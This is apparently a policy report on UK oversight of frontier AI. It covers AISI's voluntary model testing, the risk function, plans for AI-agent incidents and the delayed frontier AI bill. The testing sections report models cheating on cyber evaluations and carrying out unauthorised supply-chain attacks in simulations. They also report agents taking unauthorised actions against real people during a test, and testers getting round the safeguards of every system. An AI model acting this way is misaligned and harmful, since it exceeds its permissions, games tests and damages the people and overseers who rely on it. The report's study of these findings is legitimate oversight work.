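If an official puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 2%, the likelihood score is 1 and the impact score is 5, which multiply to give 5 out of a possible 25. The risk that a chatbot will make negligible spelling mistakes also scores 5 if it is almost certain to happen. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 4% to one in a million would not change its score. Departments can give some risks extra weight, and the method is adequate for ordinary projects, but it works poorly for rare disasters. If CAIRF uses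 something similar, its staff must often need to override the scores.

The next step is to find an owner for this risk, and ministers do not appear to have named one. The government did commission advice from RAND, a research organisation, which recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. RAND also recommended that developers have procedures ready for raising the alarm and containing a system, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. CAIRF can share this advice across government, but it cannot make developers follow it.

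### Advice without powers

CAIRF is a team of civil servants, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers. It cannot fine companies, demand documents from them, or tell regulators what to investigate. It depends on ministers to close any gap it finds.

Donelan's reply to the Lords gave an example of such a gap. The government's early work had found that the way the law divided responsibility for AI did not deal with the risks effectively. Businesses could be "on the hook" for risks that arose while someone else trained the model, and that they could neither understand nor fix. The bank with the biased loan system is in roughly that position. No regulator would have been well placed to reach this conclusion alone, which supports the case for a central function. But more than two years later, no general law has moved that responsibility to the developers.

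The team also relies on others to tell it what is going wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that DSIT lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The think tank wanted a reporting system that would supply information to both CAIRF and AISI. Ministers had already said in 2023 that the risk function would learn from industries that record failures and near misses. In October 2026 the government was still promising to look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI.

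Donelan was replying to a Lords committee that had complained that ministers were too slow to provide staff and money for the central teams. The committee also called the lack of agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe an "intelligence blind spot". Donelan answered that the government was building the centre in stages and had put risk assessment first. Labour ministers kept the team after the 2024 election, still in an advisory role. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they told the Commons science committee in January 2025 that the team worked with AISI and helped departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks.

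Two months later, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) focused on how departments themselves adopt AI, including problems with old computer systems, poor data, public trust, missing skills and procurement. These problems affect how safely the state uses AI, but they are separate from whether CAIRF is monitoring the right risks or whether anyone acts on its warnings.

### The AI Taskforce

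The government does not appear to have said what happened to CAIRF when it abolished DSIT in July 2026. It announced that AISI would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, but did not mention CAIRF. The toolkit, published in September, still lists CAIRF as part of DSIT. This is weak evidence that the team survived, because an earlier version from the Government Digital Service has the same wording, and officials may have forgotten to update it. CAIRF could have moved to BIST with AI policy or to the new Office with AISI, or ministers could have split it up.

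The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce now has the higher profile. It works in the same new office as AISI and the prime minister's staff. Lord Vallance chairs it, and Ollie Ilott runs it as director general, a senior civil service rank, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung became its security adviser in September, and the government also made her vice-chair of AISI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

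Ministers said they had learned from the Covid Vaccines Taskforce. That unit's goal was to get enough vaccine, which anyone could check. The AI Taskforce has to persuade the public sector to use more AI while leading work on resilience to AI's risks, and these aims will sometimes conflict. If a department wants to delay a popular AI project on safety grounds, the Taskforce has a reason to want the project to go ahead.

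In 2023 ministers said they would consider eventually giving the central functions to an independent body. Burnham has instead moved AI strategy and testing closer to the prime minister. Officials there may find it easier to get a reluctant department to act than a small team in DSIT did. But an independent body would be freer to publish an embarrassing assessment, and that freedom seems more important than influence over departments while the register remains unpublished.

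On 30 November Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Cabinet committee decisions bind all ministers, so this one could settle an argument between departments over which of them is responsible for a risk. CAIRF could only try to persuade departments. Like the Taskforce, the committee covers AI's opportunities as well as its dangers.

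### Planning for incidents caused by AI agents

On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He said that the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that existing emergency plans may not be enough because an AI incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle. An AI agent could copy itself to servers in several countries within hours, whereas a flood stays in one river basin for days. The first people to notice might be customers of a company that didn't know the agent existed.

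The government has said it is working on a plan but has not yet published one. Narayan called the work "the first steps". The Cabinet Office is working with AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations deal with cyber attacks. Narayan did not mention CAIRF, although preparing for AI risks was part of its original job.

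The government can act quickly on computers it owns. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Containing a rogue agent could be much harder, because it might be running on a private company's servers, possibly abroad. Narayan did not say in the statement who would have the authority to shut it down. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Okta who wanted ministers to consider requiring "kill switches".

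Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, argued that companies need to monitor their agents while they are running, because even a strict duty to report incidents is little use if nobody notices them. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. The government's plan also depends on early detection, since an emergency team cannot contain an agent that it hears about months later.

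## How does the AI Security Institute test models without legal powers?

AISI can examine some models before their public release, which gives the government its best chance of learning about a dangerous model early. But developers can refuse, and Anthropic reportedly did before launching a model in September 2026.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

Ian Hogarth, then chair of the AI Safety Institute, recalled in 2024 that DSIT had only one AI researcher in June 2023. The government had promised £100 million that spring for a taskforce to build its AI expertise. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments should help test new models before release, but the agreement was not legally enforceable.

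Ministers wanted to study AI before making rules for it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it effectively.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about two dozen researchers in early 2024. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that it had more than 100 technical specialists. AISI tells job applicants that it has "substantial funding" but gives no figure, while figures quoted in 2025 put its budget at about £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

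The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That left biased lending and hiring to the sector regulators. The change was only partial, since AISI still studies how AI influences people, including in a large study of political persuasion that *Science* published in December 2025.

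### How a test works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI has a general research agreement with Google DeepMind, which they expanded in December 2025, and has worked with Microsoft since May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their arrangements with AISI as voluntary. A general agreement makes cooperation easier, but the developer can still hold back a particular model.

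*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the AI Security Institute's fullest public account of its method, though some details have probably changed since. AISI chose models it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It admitted this could miss other dangerous systems.

Before AISI received each model, its staff wrote down the tasks, the scoring and the comparisons they would make, and drafted the report. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a release is imminent and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming interpretation after seeing the results.

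AISI then needed more access than an ordinary customer gets. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, which can hide a model's harmful capabilities. AISI therefore asked for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, and for the ability to switch the filters on and off. It also asked for permission to train the model further, conversations with the developer's engineers and the results of the developer's own tests.

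Companies have sometimes provided even more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous requests. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company supplied models with protections ranging from none to full and let testers see its filters' scores.

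AISI's tests cover four main kinds of risk:

| Risk | What AISI wants to know | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Can the model break into computer systems? | Finding a hidden "flag" in a computer, or attacking a simulated company network |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Does it help people more than existing tools do? | Comparing people who use the model with people who use internet search, on harmless tasks |
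| Weak safeguards | Can a determined user get round the refusals and filters? | Looking for a "universal jailbreak", one method that works on many forbidden requests |
| Loss of control | Does it act against its instructions or avoid oversight? | Simulations in which an agent has a chance to sabotage research |

The 2024 plan began with automated tests, which took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, AISI's staff would spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases would go to outside experts, and perhaps to trials with human volunteers, over several weeks. If a developer handed over a model a week before launch, AISI would have time only for the quickest tests, but the developer could still truthfully say that AISI had tested it.

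AISI shares its findings with the developer. The government also uses them to inform policy, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI gives each pre-release test a code name and restricts the details to staff who need them, because the work involves trade secrets and information that could help an attacker. The public sees only what AISI publishes or what the developer chooses to include in the model's "system card", a document about the model's abilities and risks.

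If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. AISI can't delay the release, but it can try to persuade the company's engineers, warn ministers and publish its evidence, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. In October 2026 Narayan appealed directly to developers in a Cabinet Office press release: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same day, says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

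Parliament would find it hard to turn AISI's test results into a legal pass or fail, even if it wanted to. In 2024, AISI staff thought the science was not mature enough to certify any system as safe. Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if testers find no such ability, they may just not have found the right way to ask.

### What AISI has found

The clearest results concern cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of separate expert-level tasks,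 which no model could complete before April 2025.

The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation based on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version has since completed all of AISI's simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found models exceeding that rate.

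AISI next built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models captured the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

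Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the product.

The remaining protection therefore depends heavily on the safeguards. In December 2025 AISI reported that it could get round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some had become much harder to beat, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

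AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse shows how testing can lead to improvements. Between May and August 2025, AISI looked for ways round the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then tried again after OpenAI strengthened them. Its staff wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system, and developing these set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. OpenAI has an interest in reporting success, but its account includes AISI's own view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

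Tests for loss of control have been less reassuring. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. In July AISI had also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret because a model may reach the goal without showing the skill the test was meant to measure.

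On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and published an account a week later.

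The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design them. Most testing had resumed by 1 October. AISI's openness compares well with the long delay in reporting the Medicare breach. But the incident also gives developers a good reason to be careful about handing over models with their protections removed.

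### Who gave AISI access in 2026

The public record is patchy, because neither AISI nor the developers publish a complete list of models offered, refused or tested.

| Model | What is known about AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Tested; results published in April |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Tested; results published in spring |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | In AISI's tests by July |
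| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Reportedly withheld before its launch on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Tested before OpenAI published its system card on 3 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request; launched on 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Government confirmed testing on 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Tested; results published on 1 December |

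The evidence that OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. AISI must therefore have had the model before 3 September.

The evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 is weaker, because it comes from press reports. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given the model to similar American organisations but not to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

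Two weeks later the problem spread to OpenAI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either American officials finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or they did not apply the policy consistently.

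Reports also differ on why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to an order from the White House, whereas the earlier report presented it as the company's own. Britain needed to persuade only Anthropic if the choice was the company's, but if the White House ordered it, Anthropic might not have been able to help even if it was willing.

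Butcher reports that the White House restored access on 11 October after Narayan lobbied for it. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time since Politico's report, but it lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Even Gemini 4 Argon had been partly released when Narayan spoke. Google had started giving it to selected cyber defenders and partners by 1 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic likewise limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Companies now often release their strongest models in stages, so a promise of "pre-release access" means little unless it specifies which stage counts as release.

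AISI can test many other models without asking for permission. Some developers, including several in China, publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can download and run the models. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These tests help the government see which capabilities will soon be widely available, but the publisher can't recall the weights if AISI finds something alarming.

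### What consent buys

Cooperation can be fast. OpenAI and AISI met roughly once a week in 2025 and fixed problems as they found them. Ofcom's investigation of X has been much slower, partly because Ofcom has to prove a breach of the law, while a tester whose only aim is to improve a product does not.

Cooperation also gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) more detailed technical knowledge. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with supplying tools and details of safeguards that are not public. A company obeying a court order might hand over only the model. Its engineers would have less reason to explain which defences worried them, and AISI could waste weeks testing the wrong ones.

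Supporters of the voluntary approach also say that companies are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. This is plausible, but banks tell their supervisors a great deal in confidence even though those supervisors can fine them. Companies can cooperate willingly even when the law requires it, particularly if they expect to deal with the same officials for years.

AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so it might be tempted to go easy on them. The published record offers some reassurance, since AISI criticised GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in September and had still tested OpenAI's next version by 1 December. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has softened or withheld other findings to protect its access.

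The gaps in this voluntary system are easier to see. AISI can lose access to models without warning if a company or another government decides to end it, as the events of September showed. Ordinary testing can show what a model might do, but not what has already gone wrong at the developer or its customers, and no general duty requires developers to report such incidents to AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body's safety assessment differs from the company's, which is one reason it wants a separate regulator.

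Testing before release may also come too late. AISI's staff warned in October that risks were now appearing while companies were still developing their models. A developer may use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it. If the model could copy itself, steal data or sabotage the company's work, a test shortly before launch would miss the period when it could first have done so.

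An Act could give AISI a right to see models by a certain stage, with enough time for its slower tests. Labour came to office planning to make the voluntary agreements binding, but on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing, partly because he feared losing access to models altogether (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). A right of access would have helped if Anthropic alone had decided to withhold Mythos 5.1, but if the White House had forbidden the company to share it, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two governments.

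## Why has the frontier AI bill been delayed so many times?

Ministers have had a different reason for almost every delay to the frontier AI bill. In early 2025 they reportedly wanted to wait for Donald Trump's new administration. By that summer they planned to use the same bill to settle a dispute over copyright. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister doubted that the UK needed a bill.

Speeches, Labour's manifesto and parliamentary statements show what ministers promised. The reasons for the delays are harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from newspapers quoting unnamed sources, and the evidence for 2025 comes mostly from one newspaper.

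### The promises of 2024

Labour was already planning an AI law in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share test results with the state (Deniston and colleagues). The manifesto of 13 June gave less detail. It promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models (LBC, *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants*, 2024). The same sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

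Labour won the election on 4 July. In the King's Speech on 17 July, its promise was weaker, since ministers would only "seek to establish" legislation. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names each planned bill in square brackets after the policy it would carry out. It does this for the promises on local buses and an English football regulator, and for several bills that ministers planned to publish only in draft, but it names no bill after the sentence on AI.

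Newspapers had predicted an AI bill, but Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". Deniston and colleagues also found nothing about the bill's contents in the government's briefing notes, and suggested that ministers, less than two weeks into the job, had not yet worked out the details.

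According to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025), ministers intended to introduce a short bill on large language models within months of taking office, which would have made testing by AISI compulsory. Kyle, by then technology secretary, gave a looser timetable in public. On 6 November 2024, the day after Trump won the American presidential election, he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year.

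### Two delays in 2025

The short bill never appeared. The Guardian reports that ministers chose to wait and align with Trump's administration because they worried that any regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Officially, the government was still committed to legislating and was refining its proposals.

Some public events fit this account. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive AI regulation, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days later, ministers dropped the word "safety" from AISI's name. They may have had good reasons for both decisions, and neither proves that they delayed the bill to please Trump.

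The second delay came as ministers promised a broader bill. That spring, they were fighting the House of Lords, where peers wanted to use a data bill to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In May Kyle told the Commons that AI and copyright belonged in a separate, "comprehensive" bill.

Kyle made his promise on the record, but the timetable comes from press reports. On 7 June the Guardian reported that he intended to introduce the larger bill in the next session of Parliament, at least a year away. Several of its sources thought that session might open in May 2026. A government source told the paper, "We feel we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright". Tech Monitor's story relied on the Guardian's, so it does not independently confirm the delay.

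The promise of a later bill probably also helped Kyle with the Lords, because ministers could now tell peers that they would return to copyright soon. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the government did not want to prejudge its copyright consultation by putting commitments in the data bill. The data bill became law later that June without the disclosure duty.

The dispute over copyright, which had little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon, had given the frontier AI bill a second set of opponents. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush had all backed the campaign against the government's copyright plans. Any rule that satisfied the campaigners was likely to upset AI developers, and vice versa.

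### From Starmer to Burnham

Kyle left DSIT in September 2025 to become business secretary, and Liz Kendall replaced him. When the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026 (Full Fact, *The King’s Speech 2026*, 2026), the government had introduced neither the short bill nor the comprehensive one.

The next King's Speech came on 13 May, the month the Guardian's sources had predicted, but contained no AI bill. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention artificial intelligence. The closest bills in it are the Regulating for Growth Bill and a bill on cyber security. Jones called the AI bill "conspicuously absent" and noted that the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation.

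Ministers gave no reason in the speech for omitting the bill. Alliance News' *PM Starmer sets out aim for "stronger, fairer" UK* (2026) reports that Keir Starmer was fighting to stay prime minister that day, which was a more immediate problem for them. The government could still introduce a bill, because the Institute for Government notes that governments can introduce bills that were not in the speech.

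Some ministers still seem to have been considering a bill. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers had audited the government's existing powers over AI and considered making tests compulsory. An audit would be a sensible first step towards a law because it would show which powers were missing, but it could also be a way to delay the decision. The government does not appear to have published the results.

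Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July, had needed persuading that AI should have a Cabinet minister, according to Khan. Pressure for a law grew within weeks. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) links this pressure partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies had failed to "act responsibly". There were also reports of AI agents attacking the computer systems of public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

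### Narayan's changing language

Narayan resisted the pressure at Labour's conference in Liverpool in late September. He wanted countries to strengthen their defences against AI, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). Breese reports that he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

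This is a poor argument against a frontier AI bill. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners may sue it, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime.

Even if Narayan had been right, copyright law would not have protected Britain from models trained elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the case because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British companies use frontier models every day regardless of where they were trained. The agents that attacked public bodies in three countries came from American developers, and a shortage of British data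 centres would not have stopped them.

Two weeks later, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London that the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He added that ministers "won't look to law alone".

The change was mostly in tone. The promise to pass every necessary law did not commit the government to a frontier AI bill, because Narayan did not say what would make one necessary. His written statement to Parliament the same day did not mention a frontier AI bill. Instead, Narayan said that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to protect against AI's cyber and loss of control risks.

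In the speech, Narayan argued that laws were not enough. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in factories, he said, but they achieved little until an inspectorate of four people began to enforce them in 1833. He is right that a law needs experts to enforce it, and AISI has plenty of experts. But the Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors' jobs and gave them the legal right to enter mills, while AISI still has to ask developers for access.

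By 30 November, Burnham was warning of an AI "tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He had just confirmed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools. Khan reports that Burnham proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences rather than a new law.

*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December and said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away".

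| Date | Promise or position | Reason for delay | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Binding regulation" on frontier developers | None | Peter Kyle, in opposition |
| July 2024 | "Seek to establish" legislation; no bill named | None given | Peter Kyle |
| Early 2025 | Short bill postponed | Aligning with the Trump administration (reported, not announced) | Peter Kyle |
| June 2025 | "Comprehensive" bill in the next session | Adding copyright | Peter Kyle |
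| May 2026 | No AI bill in the King's Speech | None given | Keir Starmer, as prime minister |
| September 2026 | No "bill for the sake of doing a bill" | Superintelligence already impossible and illegal to build in Britain | Kanishka Narayan |
| October 2026 | "We will legislate wherever necessary" | None given; changes to the cyber bill under consideration | Kanishka Narayan |
| December 2026 | No frontier AI law | Risk of losing access to models | Jonathan Reynolds |

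### Which explanations fit the dates?

The two best-supported explanations are the government's wait for Washington and the copyright dispute, and each accounts for only part of the delay. The other explanations rest mostly on inference.

The Guardian's report directly supports the explanation that the government delayed the bill in early 2025 to align with Washington, and Britain's behaviour at the Paris summit is consistent with it. That motive cannot explain why there was no bill in the four months before Trump's election, but a new government may well need that long to draft one.

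The wish to please Washington explains the middle of 2025 less well. If that had been ministers' only aim, it would have been odd to promise a larger bill that also dealt with copyright, since American developers had at least as much to fear from copyright rules as from safety tests. Perhaps Kyle thought he could find a compromise, or expected the bill to be too far off to matter.

The American explanation is strong again for late 2026, but by then the worry had changed. In 2025 ministers reportedly feared that AI companies would find Britain less attractive. Constantin reports that by December 2026 Reynolds feared a law could cut Britain off from the most advanced models. He had a recent example, because the White House had shown that autumn that it could interrupt AISI's access. Ministers in early 2025 had no such example, and it would be a mistake to assume that the same fear drove their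 decision.

Kyle's statement to the Commons is good evidence that ministers wanted to deal with copyright and AI in the same bill. But the short bill was already late by then, so the copyright dispute cannot have caused the first delay.

It may well have prolonged the second. The government source who spoke to the Guardian said that work on copyright would begin "in earnest" only after the data bill had passed, so in June 2025 much of the larger bill had yet to be designed. But ministers had chosen to combine the two subjects. At any time before May 2026 they could have gone back to the short bill and left copyright for later, so something else must explain why they did not.

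Concern for growth and investment may also explain the delay. Starmer's government cared a great deal about growth, as its pressure on regulators showed. The Guardian's account of early 2025 gives investment as the reason for following Washington, so this explanation overlaps with the one about US alignment.

The government's focus on growth does not by itself explain the delay, because growth was a priority throughout. In the July 2024 King's Speech, the government called economic growth a "fundamental mission" and promised AI legislation a few sentences later, so ministers evidently thought then that they could have both. It seems reasonable to infer that they later came to expect a law to cost more in lost investment, but no minister has published an estimate of that cost.

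Public opinion does not seem to have delayed the bill. In March 2025 two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a survey in which 88% of people thought the government or regulators should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Ministers could still ignore the result fairly safely, because people who support this power in a survey might not change their vote over it.

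The frontier AI bill has had to compete for parliamentary time with an unusually full government programme. The Institute for Government counted 40 bills in the 2024 King's Speech and its accompanying memorandum, the most since 2005. The UK government's *King's Speech to build a stronger and fairer Britain* promised more than 35 bills and draft bills for the session that began in May 2026.

But the first session lasted more than 21 months, when a year is more usual, and the frontier AI bill was supposed to be short. In that session, DSIT found time to pass the data bill and introduce the cyber security bill. Ministers also banned the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which the manifesto had promised in the same sentence as the frontier AI rules. They found time for AI legislation when they agreed on what it should do.

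Departments compete for places in the legislative programme, and the data and cyber bills may have used up DSIT's share. If so, ministers had to choose between bills and put the frontier AI bill last. But a shortage of parliamentary time would not explain why they do not appear to have published even a draft, which would have taken up almost no debating time. The lack of a draft suggests that they had not agreed on the policy.

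Ministerial turnover may help explain why the comprehensive bill disappeared, but it did not cause the first two delays, which happened under the same prime minister, technology secretary and department. Kyle had promised the comprehensive bill, then moved to another department three months later. His successor, Kendall, had made no such promise and may have found the plan easier to drop. This is a guess, because neither appears to have explained what happened to the bill.

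The abolition of DSIT in July 2026 caused more disruption. According to Breese, the government was still arguing in the autumn over how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. But it did not have to start from nothing, because Narayan had already worked at DSIT. Reynolds was much newer to the subject and had been in the job for less than five months when he ruled out the law. Narayan, who had promised to legislate wherever necessary, works partly in Reynolds's department.

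## What was the bill going to require of frontier developers?

Ministers never published a draft of the frontier AI bill, so any account of its likely contents has to rely on official papers, ministers' public remarks and press reports, which vary in reliability. The most detailed official paper comes from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which never promised a bill. Labour did promise one, but described it in little more than a sentence in its manifesto, another in a King's Speech and some remarks by Peter Kyle.

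Kyle wanted the bill to make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and AISI independent of his department. The Guardian reported that companies would have had to hand over their models for testing. In 2025 ministers added copyright to the planned bill, which probably meant making developers disclose their training data.

### The Conservatives' test for binding duties

The Conservatives set out when they would legislate in February 2024, in their response to the white paper consultation. The UK government expected every country to need legislation eventually, but said it would consider binding measures only if:

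- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- ministers had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- compulsory measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

Voluntary measures looked promising at the time. Before the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary had asked seven frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. But ministers warned that companies' commercial interests might not match the public good, and that voluntary promises would be harder to manage if more companies built very capable models.

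The condition about voluntary measures is the easiest to meet, because one uncooperative company is enough. AISI's loss of access to several models in September 2026 arguably met it, although the White House may have been more to blame than the developers. The condition about innovation gives a reluctant minister the most room to refuse. Jonathan Reynolds made this kind of argument in December 2026, when he objected that a law could lead to Britain losing access to the best models.

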